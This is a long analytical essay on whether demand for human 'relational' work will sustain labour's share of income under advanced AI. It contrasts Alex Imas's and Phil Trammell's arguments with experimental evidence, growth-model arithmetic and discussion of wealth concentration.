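Alex Imas's *What will be scarce?* (2026) centres on this shift. He uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy that sells human-intrinsic goods, and he includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff as well as artists. A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of the work. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas gives the example of a doctor who leaves insurance forms and phone calls to AI but still tells patients their diagnosis and supports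 them. He counts the job as relational if patients will pay more to have a person do that part.

Imas's main precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food got cheaper, spending and workers moved to manufacturing and later to services. Imas expects AI to make most of today's goods cheap in the same way, which would leave people with more money for things they want from other people. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but thinks relational work will keep it well above zero. He is more confident about rich countries than about poor ones, many of which rely on making commodities for export.

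Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, a company with an interest in the public believing that AI will leave people plenty to do. He co-wrote two of the four main studies behind his argument.

He opens with the coffee chain Starbucks, which automated much of its work, decided that this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said customers were staying longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. But machines could supply cups and seats, so only the notes suggest that customers value the barista as a person. Starbucks also made this choice with today's machines, which can't chat with a regular customer while making a latte.

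Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) provide more systematic evidence in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*. They studied why countries move from farming to manufacturing and then to services as they develop. Farming might lose workers because food gets cheaper (what they call a price effect) or because richer people want other things (an income effect). To separate the two, they used data on 39 countries since the Second World War and household surveys from the United States and India.

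Comin and colleagues find that income effects explain over 73% of the within-country shifts in employment between sectors that their model predicts. Imas, who cites the version published in 2021, gives the figure as over 75%. Earlier research found a smaller role for income, partly because it used formulas in which income effects fade as people get richer. Comin and colleagues find no sign of such fading. In their data, spending on services relative to manufactured goods keeps rising with income at about the same rate across households with very different budgets.

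Small differences of this kind add up as incomes grow. Suppose people spend $1 on relational services for every $4 on everything else, and this ratio doubles whenever their real income quadruples. Relational services would then rise from 20% of spending to 50% once incomes were 16 times as high, and to 80% once they were 256 times as high.

But Comin and colleagues divide the economy into farming, manufacturing and services, and services include banking and mobile phone contracts as well as nursing. People who spend more on services as they get richer don't necessarily want more contact with other people. Comin and colleagues also report that the effect of income on demand varies widely between services. Their result supports Imas's view that income matters more than prices, but it doesn't show that spending will next shift towards human contact.

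Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, comes closer to the question by asking how much labour goes into what people buy. Using American data on all kinds of consumer spending, he finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Economic growth should therefore raise labour's share of income. That share has fallen instead, which Hubmer attributes to changes in technology.

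Goods can be labour-intensive only because nobody has yet found a way to automate them. A rich family that hires a lawyer buys many hours of human work, but it may only want to win the case and would switch to an AI that won more often. The lawyer's hours and the violinist's hours count the same in Hubmer's data.

Imas also cites the 2022 Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. The gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. He adds that relational industries employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That is an upper limit on the number of relational jobs, since it includes everyone in those industries, whether or not customers care that a person does their job.

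As people get richer, changes in what they buy can affect wages. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* estimates the size of this effect in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Sectors that grow with income employ many high- and low-skilled workers, such as surgeons and waiters, and fewer in between. The paper attributes 42% of the increase in high-skilled workers' relative wages to rising and more unequal incomes. For low-skilled workers the figure is 210%, so these changes in demand alone would have raised their relative wages by about twice as much as they actually rose. About a quarter of the overall effect came from greater inequality. If AI made a few people very rich, their spending could therefore still create demand for relational work, but the people doing it would depend heavily on a small number of customers.

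### Paying for what others can't have

Imas thinks the demand for relational goods is hard to satisfy, because part of their appeal is that others want them and can't have them. However rich everyone becomes, only one person can own the original of a painting. Imas and Madarász tested this motive in four experiments in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023).

In the first, 118 people at a university earned $15 for a simple task and could spend it on a T-shirt designed for the laboratory. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered more than the price bought the shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by understating what it was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to choose people who couldn't buy the shirt. The median offer from the others was $5, compared with $2.50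 when everyone could buy. The average rose less, by nearly 50%.

Another experiment offered 100 people online a print of a painting by Imas or Madarász. They said what they would pay if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if a random 40 of them couldn't. The median rose from $4 to $6. Imas writes in his essay that it "nearly doubles", but the study reports an increase of nearly 50%.

A third experiment, with 446 people, varied how much the excluded people wanted the print. If they wanted it at least as much as the buyer did, raising the number who might miss out from one to three increased the average offer by 68 cents. If they wanted it less, their exclusion made no difference. This suggests that buyers enjoyed having something that others were missing, and weren't simply treating scarcity as a sign of quality. When buyers knew that others wanted the print more than they did,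 about half offered more as exclusion increased, while a fifth offered less.

None of these experiments compared human work with machine work. A factory can also make just one copy of a T-shirt, so a taste for exclusivity could benefit the owners of machines as much as it benefits workers. The argument for human work also requires that people find machine-made things less exclusive than human-made things that are just as rare.

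Imas and Graelin Mandel tested this by asking people to bid for physical art prints. Some bidders believed the print was the only copy, while others believed there were many. Being unique added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Imas explains that people see AI art as reproducible no matter how few copies the seller promises to make.

This is the most direct evidence for his argument, but he describes it only briefly. His essay doesn't give the number of bidders or the size of their bids. In the interview with Patel, he says that people paid real money, that the larger edition had 500 copies, and that the number of copies made no difference to the value of AI prints. In his essay, however, exclusivity adds 21% to the value of AI art. Both versions favour human artists, but companies can profit from limited editions of AI art if the essay is right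 and can't if the interview is.

Buyers in the experiments by Imas and Madarász spent small amounts of money they had just received. Someone who offers an extra $2 for a print may not pay an extra $10,000 a year for a human teacher if an AI teacher gets better results. Wanting to own what others can't also seems a more natural reason to buy art than to hire a nurse. For care work, the wish for another person's company and sympathy is more relevant. Imas says economists have no data on how much customers would pay for such company and sympathy.

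### Can buyers tell who did the work?

Researchers can test whether people prefer work because a person made it by showing everyone the same work and changing only the label. Any difference in ratings then can't come from the quality of the work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many such experiments. People like a painting less, and find it less beautiful and less profound, if they believe that AI made it, even when they say they can't tell human and AI works apart. Experiments with music have found similar effects.

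The experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people rated a work lower even when AI had only helped a human artist. If customers feel the same about other services, Imas's doctor might lose some of her appeal by leaving most of the job to machines.

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for similar work by AI. But saying so didn't require them to spend any money, and evidence from real markets is less encouraging for artists. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online market for images that began to accept AI-generated ones. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, its buyers included people who needed a picture for a blog post or a pamphlet. Goldberg is concerned that AI could push human artists out of such markets. In *Does Generative AI Crowd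 Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a website for sharing illustrations. They found that artists who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, reduced their uploads more than other artists did.

These markets show how AI competes with people when the buyer just needs a picture. They provide little evidence about buyers who want a portrait by a particular artist. But far more people may need pictures for pamphlets than want portraits, and most buyers of accounting, translation or legal advice may also need only the result.

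Workers can earn more from a preference for human work only if buyers know who did it. Columbia Business School describes a test with 28 images, half by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. People generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure. Anyone selling AI art therefore has a reason to say that a person made it. If buyers would pay $14.40 for a unique print by a person and $12.10 for one by AI, but suspected that half of all "human" labels were false, they might offer about $13.25. Honest artists would lose half of the premium for human work, and dishonest sellers would gain the same amount.

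Certificates could help buyers tell whether a person made something. Purdue University reports research suggesting that copyright could do this if governments granted it only to works with enough human input. Buyers could then take copyright as a sign that a person had contributed to a work, and would pay more for it. Imas expects certifying the origin of goods to be one of the new jobs. But inspectors would have to know how a work was made, and a novelist can copy out an AI's draft by hand.

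Customers can more easily check that a person is doing the work when the service is face to face. Parents can see who is looking after their child, but someone who messages an online therapist can't see who is answering. If robots eventually look and move exactly like people, parents might also need a certificate showing that the carer is human.

Tastes could also change. Everyone in these experiments grew up when people made nearly all art and provided nearly all care. Children who learn to read with an AI tutor may feel no need for a human one. Susskind suggests that people might even come to prefer some art because AI made it, if the AI could draw on the whole record of human experience instead of a single life.

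## Can demand for human work keep up with everything machines will invent?

Labour's share of income may keep falling even if buyers never lose their taste for human work. Trammell thinks this taste will slow the fall, but that the share will still approach zero in the long run. In his formula the share climbs towards 100% once people have all the machine goods they could want, but most of his Forethought essay explains why he doesn't expect this to happen.

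This forecast is about the labour share, and Trammell takes no position on whether real wages will rise. He also mentions two ways the forecast could be wrong without much difference to most workers. The share could level off somewhere below 5%, or a few star entertainers could earn a sizeable share while everyone else's pay shrank to almost nothing as a fraction of the economy.

### Other things that stay scarce

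Labour does well in the formula because its quantity is fixed while machine goods multiply. But other things are also in fixed or limited supply, including natural beaches, historic objects, land, minerals and the flight paths that controllers can clear for private jets. Some machine-made goods stay scarce too, because one company holds the patent or because factories can't yet make enough of a new invention.

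Suppose people value beaches exactly as much as they value human labour, and there is one unit of each per person. Once machine goods are almost free, people split their spending equally between beaches and labour, so labour's share approaches 50% instead of 100%. With nine such goods besides labour, it approaches 10%. Other scarce goods therefore limit labour's share, but they don't push it to zero unless people keep finding more of them to value. Today's figures don't support either side. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP and arts, entertainment and recreation 1.1%, with wages in that sector amounting to less than 0.6% of GDP.

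Trammell also discusses "contest goods", such as weapons, legal services, marketing and cybersecurity, which people buy to get ahead of a rival. Suppose two firms are fighting over $1 million in court, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work on the case. Each side then does best by spending $250,000, which buys 500 hours of legal work at $500 an hour. If AI does the same work for 5 cents an hour, each side still spends $250,000 but gets 5 million hours.

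Spending that stays constant like this would keep labour's share below 100% but wouldn't drive it to zero. Trammell considers this a natural middle case, and thinks the share of income spent on contests could also rise or fall. Beyond some point, more legal argument may not change a judge's mind, and spending on law would then shrink as a share of the economy. In war, a large enough force might win almost every time, because luck would no longer save the weaker side. Each country would then have as much reason to add to an enormous arsenal as to a small one, and military spending could take an ever-larger share of income. Such arms races threaten labour's share, though countries have sometimes agreed to restrain them.

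### Wants without a ceiling

People may never get enough of some things that machines can provide. Trammell's clearest example is philanthropy. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness in the world as possible could pay for machines that run happy artificial minds, and she might value every unit of machines used this way at 0.1, however many there are already. Another unit of machine goods would then never be worth less than 0.1 to her, whereas in the original formula its value falls to 0.00045 once there are 10 units per person. If everyone shared her values, labour's share would be 27% instead of 99% with 10 units per person, and under 4% with 100.

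Very few people would still want more machines when everybody else has plenty, but Trammell argues that in principle one such person could be enough. That person will save more than everybody else and can eventually own most of the capital.

Longer life is another want that might have no limit, but a footnote in the Forethought essay notes that people who discount the future do reach one, because distant years count for so little. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the first hundred years provide 86% of the value of living forever.

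Imas expects the desire for status to support human work, because people will want things that others can't have. Trammell replies that people also gain status by owning productive assets. They buy sports teams, racehorses, newspapers and famous hotels, often accepting a lower return for the prestige. He thinks this was part of why Elon Musk bought Twitter and Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin. Some people simply want to rank higher among the world's richest.

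Over time, people who compete by investing will own a growing share of the wealth. Suppose two equally rich people each earn 10% a year on their fortunes. One spends most of it on a large household staff, so her fortune grows by 2% a year. The other spends little, and his grows by 9%. After 50 years he has about 28 times as much as she does, and his tastes influence what the economy produces far more than hers do.

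In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel's present-day example is Mark Zuckerberg, who pays martial arts instructors and dancers but holds most of his wealth in shares of Meta, which spends its money on data centres. Imas answers that past industrialists wanted to be admired, so they ended up buying things and building libraries. He also expects the rich to spend more if capital becomes so plentiful that investing earns less. But he accepts that a person who wanted wealth only for its own sake would behave as Patel describes.

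Trammell says such people have always existed, and hold little of today's wealth only because they died and their heirs squandered the money or their foundations gave it away. If rich people lived much longer, or set up trusts that never stopped reinvesting, a few of them could end up owning most of the economy. The argument holds even if these unusual tastes are rare, but it requires a fortune to survive decades or centuries of taxes, lawsuits, bad investments and changes of government, which few fortunes have managed so far.

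### Human services take time

Most work today produces things that people can enjoy without giving up anything but money. A shirt takes no longer to wear if a person sewed it. If people are valuable only for their human touch, customers will have to spend time with them to benefit, and that time will have other uses. Trammell shows this with a second formula for a person's satisfaction:

(1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

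K is again the quantity of machine goods, but L is now the fraction of her time she spends with human performers, teachers or carers. N measures how good the machine-made alternatives are. An hour with people is worth 1 to her, and an hour with machines is worth N(1 − e^−K). If K is 5 and N is 0.5, an hour with machines is worth about 0.5, so she prefers people. If N rises to 2, an hour with machines is worth about 2, and she won't spend any time with people even if they work for free.

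People already turn down free things because of the time they take. Trammell would pay to avoid watching most films. He also says that a rich passenger who prefers Waymo's driverless taxis won't take an Uber just because it's free. A dinner cooked by a person likewise uses up appetite that the diner could have saved for a better one, and a handmade chair takes up room. Trammell cites a 2026 argument by Yanagimoto that the time it takes to raise children helps explain why people have fewer than they used to, and why subsidies do so little to change this. Raising a child is about as enjoyable as ever, while the alternatives keep improving.

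If this argument is right, it is worse news for workers than the arguments about scarcity and status, because it applies to wages as well as the labour share. Nobody can earn a living by providing a service that customers won't accept even for free.

But the formula exaggerates how suddenly people would switch. It treats the tenth hour of human company in a week as worth as much as the first, so people spend either all their time with others or none. If the first hour is worth more, most people will still spend some time together even when machine entertainment is superb. A reader of the essay also objects that some services can't exist without people, and that hardly anyone would want to live in a future as the only human.

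Consumers can also enjoy some human work without spending extra time. A waiter can serve a meal that a machine cooked, and a listener can enjoy in four minutes a song that took years to write. Trammell accepts the point about songs, but he doubts that people will care about a trivial human contribution, such as a single human stitch in a machine-made sweater. Songs also may not support many musicians, because one recording can serve millions of listeners.

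### Singers in Mongolia

Trammell puts most weight on the things machines will invent. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who apply his original formula to their own economy. Their neighbours produce horses, cheese and yurts, and hardly anybody sings for a living. The economists reason that as people get better at producing horses and cheese, they will eventually have enough of both, while a song will take a singer as long to perform as it does now. They conclude that people will one day spend nearly all their income on songs.

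A thousand years later, people still spend nearly all their income on things other than songs. The economists were right that nobody wants an endless supply of horses, but they didn't foresee cars and smartphones. Once they have enough horses, almost anyone would rather have their first smartphone than twice as many horses. New goods kept raising the satisfaction people could get from things other than songs.

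In this example, people made the cars and smartphones. Singers didn't take over the economy, but workers as a whole kept their share of income. The history shows that new goods can keep one kind of human performance from absorbing everyone's spending, but it doesn't show what happens when machines make the new goods without human help. Trammell has to argue for that separately.

The outcome depends on how much satisfaction each doubling of the number of machines adds. Suppose there are 10 machines per person and labour's share is 9%. Some of the machines make goods and others invent them, and both count as capital, because the profits from new goods pay for the research. Labour's share then changes as follows:

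| Machines per person | Satisfaction from machines can't rise above a fixed ceiling | Each doubling of machines adds as much satisfaction as the last | Each doubling adds 41% more than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 9% | 1% |

Labour's share can fall sharply even without extraordinary inventions. In the last column, a hundredfold increase in machines makes people only ten times as satisfied with what machines provide, and labour's share still falls from 9% to 1%. To keep it from falling, each doubling of machines would have to add no more satisfaction than the one before. Trammell thinks advanced AI could invent so many things that people won't approach a firm ceiling on satisfaction for an extremely long time.

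He also expects a growing share of income to go to research. No quantity of old goods can make up for a missing new one, and if inventions get harder to find, it makes sense to use more and more machines to look for them. In the United States, spending on research and development has risen from less than 1% of GDP before 1950 to 3.5% today. Most of that money now pays people, but in a fully automated economy it would go to the owners of machines.

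People can also invent new human services, including new kinds of performance. But these services are limited to what a human body and mind can do, whereas Trammell sees practically no limit on what superintelligent machines could make.

### Is a person like a brand of soda?

Suppose 7Up and Coke were the only sodas, and the supply of 7Up grew without end while the supply of Coke stayed the same. The price of 7Up would eventually fall faster than its quantity rose, so people would spend a growing share of their soda money on Coke.

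Americans now drink several times as much soda per person as they did a century ago, yet Coca-Cola Original's share of sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%. Coke lost share because other companies had no reason to make endless amounts of 7Up, so they developed new drinks, and each one won over some of Coke's customers. Coke's share fell even though the Coca-Cola Company can choose how much Coke to sell to make the most money. Workers have no such power, since nobody can limit the supply of labour across every industry to keep wages high.

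The same incentive would be much stronger if labour kept its share of a much larger economy. Suppose output grew a millionfold while people worked the same hours and labour's share stayed constant. An hour of work that costs $30 today would then cost $30 million in today's goods. Anyone who could charge $20 million for something people liked as much as an hour with a human nurse would win the nurse's customers. Labour could keep its share only if no machine could ever provide such a substitute, even with that much money available to develop one.

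Trammell admits that people may be harder to replace than sodas. Audiences spend more on watching humans play chess than on watching computers, and he finds it hard to imagine that they will ever pay less to watch humans play football than to watch robots. Perhaps no amount of research would produce anything they preferred to Lionel Messi. But every product has its own identity. Drinkers pay a little extra for champagne from Champagne or beer brewed by Trappist monks, and other drinks have still taken a growing share of the market.

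He also compares the *Mona Lisa*, worth about $900 million if its 1962 insurance value has kept up with inflation, with the film *The Da Vinci Code*, which earned about $1.2 billion in cinemas in today's money. This comparison is weaker than the one with soda because the film had human actors, so its success doesn't show that people would choose entertainment without humans in it.

Building more machines doesn't always lead to valuable new uses for them, either. Oil began as a fuel for lamps, then powered cars and jets and became a raw material for plastics, and its share of GDP rose while production grew a thousandfold. Until recently, computing went the other way. Patel cites Charles Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, although the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. New uses for computers added less value than falling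 prices took away. But Patel also notes that Nvidia's H100, a chip for running AI, cost more to rent in June 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had become available. If rents stay high as supply keeps growing, that would support Trammell's view that intelligent machines keep finding valuable things to do.

### What happened to American workers' share

The race between new technology and the wish for labour-intensive goods has already been running for decades in the United States. Hubmer found that technology won, and a 2018 draft of his paper shows by how much. It divides the change in labour's share into three parts, in percentage points:

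| | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers replaced labour with capital | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
| People got richer and bought more labour-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Buyers switched to goods that had become cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Total in the model (rounded) | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |

Rising incomes made up for about 60% of the loss over the whole period. Until the early 1980s they made up for all of it, and labour's share stayed roughly constant. Then the price of equipment relative to consumer goods began falling by about 6% a year instead of 3%. Producers replaced labour faster, while the yearly effect of rising incomes stayed about the same. In the data, labour's share fell by 6.6 points, somewhat more than in the model.

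This is the best historical evidence for Trammell's position, but it doesn't directly measure new goods. Hubmer attributes the fall to capital being a gross substitute for labour, which means capital's share rises as machines get cheaper. Trammell thinks instead that more capital would have lowered capital's share if inventors and entrepreneurs hadn't kept finding new uses for it. Hubmer's model has a fixed list of 362 goods, and Trammell points out that each entry covers many products that change over time. A car from 1950 and a car from 2007 are in the same category, so the data can't show how much of the shift came from new products and how much from cheaper ways to make old ones.

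The result also depends on how fast equipment improves. Before 1982, when progress was slower, a growing taste for labour-intensive goods was enough to keep labour's share of income stable. AI that made machines cheaper much faster would also make people richer much faster, so it would speed up both the substitution of machines for workers and the shift in demand toward labour-intensive goods.

### What Imas and Trammell disagree about

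Imas ended his essay on relational work with a reply to Trammell, whose essay had come out about three weeks earlier. He claims that spending and jobs in rich countries will move towards relational work and that labour's share will stay substantial even if it shrinks, but he doesn't claim that it will rise.

He thinks Trammell's examples make human work look rarer than it is. Performers are a tiny part of the economy, but relational work also includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. He also explains the decline of craftsmen over the past two centuries differently. Factories made cheap shirts and chairs when most families could barely afford clothes and furniture, so those families bought the cheaper product. Once machine-made goods are cheap enough for everybody, he expects people to pay for the human element again. He says people who can afford anything already do, since billionaires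 buy handmade clothes and art and eat food picked and cooked by hand.

Trammell commented under the essay that what rich people buy today shows little about what everybody will buy later. At any given time, the rich spend more than the poor on human work, and he thinks this has probably been true since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share they spend on human performers is still close to zero. Watching someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income wouldn't have revealed how an American with $40,000 spends her money in 2026, because the American can buy things that no medieval lord could have had at any price.

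Imas objected to the comparison because a medieval lord who wanted a coat had to buy one made by a person, while a billionaire today can buy a perfect factory-made coat and still goes to a tailor. Since shops are already full of machine-made alternatives, Imas expects new inventions to include relational services, not simply replace them. Trammell replied that the billionaire may go to the tailor only because nobody has yet invented something he would prefer.

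Imas conceded that he had overstated the difference between his question and Trammell's. If he expects labour's share to stay substantial however advanced machines become, he and Trammell disagree about the same quantity. If he means only the next few decades, they could both be right, because labour's share could be 30% in 2070 and still approach zero later. In the conversation with Patel, Imas also agreed that labour's share would go to zero if new machine-made goods arrived fast enough and human services didn't expand in the same way. Neither he nor Trammell has an estimate of how fast that would have to be.

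They also define human work differently. Trammell admitted that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, spending on relational work may have risen a lot over the centuries, unlike spending on performers. That would make the historical evidence more favourable to Imas's view. But most patients have paid doctors mainly to get well rather than for human company.

### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

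Long records of spending on live human services would help, if they covered servants, tutors and nurses as well as singers. Researchers would also need to separate how much people value a task from how much they value having a person do it. Imas, who told Patel that economists need a "Manhattan Project for data", suggests asking customers to choose between a service that machines provide entirely and one in which a person still does a single part, such as telling patients their diagnosis. Differences in what people will pay would show which jobs are relational, and to what degree.

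Researchers could test Trammell's point about new goods more directly by using household surveys to compare families with the same real income in different decades. If new products draw money away from human services, a family with $100,000 today should buy fewer hours of other people's time than a family with the same purchasing power did in 1980. Hours are a better measure than spending because the price of human services has risen relative to factory goods. But families might also buy fewer hours because of the higher price, so researchers would have to estimate how strongly buyers respond to prices. Imas says economists lack good estimates of that.

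Experiments on how people spend their time would be cheaper to run. Researchers could offer people a free hour with a human tutor or performer and a free hour with the best AI alternative, and repeat the offer every year as AI improves. If a growing number of people turned down the human, Trammell's second formula would be starting to apply. If people's preference for the human stayed stable, that would support Imas, but only for the AI alternatives available at the time. As Patel points out, nobody can measure how much people would spend on a drug that AI has not yet invented.

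## Would a small share of a much larger economy be enough?

Imas and Trammell argue about labour's share of income. But people who earn their living in the human niche, the paid work left for humans when machines supply most labour, also need to know what their pay will buy. One percent of an economy a hundred times the size of today's would equal everything today's economy produces. That seems like plenty, unless rents rise as fast as output or a few celebrities collect nearly all of it.

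### What gets cheap and what stays expensive

A worker earns 100 a month and spends 30 on rent and 70 on other things. Years later she earns 150. Machines have cut the price of the other things by 99%, but rent for the same home has risen to 150.

| What a month's pay buys | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Months of rent on her home | 3.3 | 1 |
| Machine-made goods, in units that used to cost 1 | 100 | 15,000 |
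| Everything she used to buy, home included | 100% | 99.5% |

Her real wage has fallen by 70%, risen 150-fold or hardly changed, depending on the row. A real wage is pay divided by a price index, so the result depends on which purchases the index covers. The last row is based on what she bought before. If she moves to a home half the size for 75 and spends the other 75 on machine-made goods, an index based on her new purchases shows a 75-fold rise, because they would have cost her 7,515 at the old prices. A forecast that "the real wage" will rise therefore means little unless it specifies which goods the index covers.

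The best way to tell whether she has lost anything is to check whether she can still afford everything she used to buy. If she can, she is no worse off materially, because she could buy the same things again. Here she is 0.7 short, which she would barely notice. At a rent of 300 she would have to leave her home, and how much that hurt would depend on whether she could find a smaller one. If even a single room cost more than she earned, nearly free clothes and films would do little to make up for it.

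How far prices fall also matters to workers whose pay drops. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers do better if AI beats them by a wide margin at the jobs it takes over. The article doesn't assume that AI replaces all human labour. For example, a worker might spend half her pay of 100 on things machines now make, and then see her pay fall to 80. If those things become 10% cheaper, her old purchases cost 95 and she is about 16% worse off. If they become 90% cheaper, her old purchases cost 55 and she is about 45% better off.

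It is unclear whether housing would stay expensive. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel note that the price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of what a buyer pays for is therefore the building or its closeness to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less as sources of value. Machines could put up buildings cheaply, and people who no longer commute could live anywhere. But a nurse or barista whose customers pay for her presence has to live near them. If most remaining jobs are like this, workers may be the last people who still need a home in an expensive city.

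Human services won't become more affordable to her either. If she wants a human teacher for her children, and the teacher earns as much as she does, an hour's pay will buy her at most an hour of the teacher's time, however productive machines become. Only people with other income, or with much higher pay, could afford more hours of other people's work than they work themselves.

### A few stars and everybody else

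Labour could keep a large share of income without most workers seeing much of it. Suppose an economy of 100 workers produces 100 and pays 60 in wages, shared equally. Output then grows a hundredfold, the labour share falls to 30%, and five workers become stars who collect 2,900 of the 3,000 paid in wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 30% |
| Average pay | 0.6 | 30 |
| Pay of each star | 0.6 | 580 |
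| Pay of each of the other 95 | 0.6 | 1.05 |

Average pay has risen fiftyfold. A typical worker earns 75% more than before, but the 95 typical workers together receive 1% of output, down from 57%. If the stars took 2,970 instead of 2,900, everyone else would earn about half their original pay, but the labour share and average pay would not change. Most growth models in this debate have only one kind of worker, so the two cases look the same in them.

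In a footnote to *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell also compares people to horses. Breeders still raise racehorses, but in far smaller numbers than the horses that once pulled carts, because few people would pay for the upkeep of an ordinary horse. Wages could likewise fall for everyone except, say, a few exceptional musicians.

The kind of work people want from each other would matter a lot. Spending on recorded music tends to go to a few people, but even a famous carer can't look after thousands of patients. If demand shifts mostly towards care and teaching, as Imas expects, many people could earn a living from that work. If it shifts towards fame and exclusivity, the motive his experiments tested, a few workers could earn most of the money. The figure to watch would be the median wage relative to output per person, which falls from 60% to about 1% in the example.

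### Living off what one owns

People receive rent, dividends and pensions as well as wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that full automation will probably make most people vastly better off even though it makes wages collapse. They work at Mechanize, a company that is trying to automate labour, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it. Barnett has also put a 1 in 3 chance on wages falling below subsistence within 20 years.

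Barnett and colleagues' first precedent is child labour. Farming families used to need five-year-olds to work, but stopped sending children to work once machines had made the family rich enough. Their second is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Citizens get a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Barnett and colleagues suggest that with trillions of machine workers, all of humanity could live like Qatari citizens. They calculate that if GDP rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult over $150,000 a year.

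The arithmetic is plausible. Paying that to roughly 270 million adults would cost about $40 trillion a year, which is more than the country now produces but only around an eighth of an economy ten times as large. The precedents offer weaker support. Children who stopped working had parents to feed them, and Qatari citizens have a state that treats the oil as theirs. Migrants in Qatar live in the same rich economy but receive few of its benefits. A person whose government owned or taxed no machines might be in the same position as those migrants, or a worse one.

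Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing before full automation "may live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They think this risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, where public social spending has grown from less than 10% of GDP a century ago to between 15% and 35%. They argue that the rich would have stopped this growth long ago if they had as much political power as people suppose.

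They also expect even small savings to be enough for a comfortable retirement. Figures in Trammell and Patel's essay offer a way to check. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the bottom half own 1%. If all income went to shareholders in these proportions, people in the bottom half would receive the following:

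| Output per person compared with today | Average income in the bottom half, compared with today's overall average |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 20% |
| 50 times | 100% |
| 100 times | 200% |

Small holdings could eventually be enough, but not after only a tenfold rise in output. At 15% growth a year, a fiftyfold rise would take 28 years, and people would need to support themselves in the meantime. Average holdings also don't show how many people own nothing. About 42% of Americans own no shares, even indirectly through a fund, and about 25% have no wealth after subtracting debts. Among the poorer half, homes typically make up about half of what wealth they have, and Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or chips. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so small investors can't buy their shares directly.

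Income from ownership would also affect pay in the niche. People with good dividends can turn down badly paid jobs or do only work they enjoy. If many carers did this, the remaining ones could charge more. Without dividends or transfers, millions of people would have to compete for the same jobs at whatever wage was offered. The same demand for human company could therefore support comfortable part-time work in a country where most people have other income, but lead to miserable wages where they don't.

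### Wealth that doesn't stop concentrating

Trammell and Patel are much less hopeful about how widely people would share the wealth. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so inequality grows from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich built more factories, each factory earned less and workers became more valuable, so part of the benefit went to wages. Machines that don't need workers would remove both of these limits on inequality.

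Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 today for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go far beyond that and keep rising, because some people will save more than others and the owners of large fortunes will find better investments. Without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to the most patient heirs of those who were richest when full automation arrived.

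Today a family that loses its savings can rebuild them from wages, and poor countries have caught up with rich ones by giving their workers imported machines. If wages were a hundredth of average income, work would do little to help either families or countries catch up.

Even so, workers would not necessarily be poor in absolute terms. In a note added to the essay, Trammell and Patel write that wages "may even be very high" after full automation. Someone whose earnings rise from 0.6 to 1.05 can buy more, however rich her neighbours are. She loses out only where the rich want the same scarce things as she does. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beach and ignoring the ordinary houses around Kansas City. If they are right, extreme inequality would damage her living standard less than her influence, though it would hurt both if the rich wanted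 her land for data centres.

### Could a tax on capital hurt the workers it is meant to help?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts both the forecast and the remedy. He argues that people will save only if they earn enough after tax, so a tax on capital would fall on workers for as long as they depended on machines.

In a simple economy, for example, output is √(K × L), where K is capital and L is labour. There is one unit of labour, capital doesn't wear out, and savers insist on a 5% return after tax. If half of all capital income is taxed, capital must earn 10% before tax, so people let the capital stock shrink until it does.

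| | No tax | Half of capital income taxed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 25 |
| Output | 10 | 5 |
| Wages | 5 | 2.5 |
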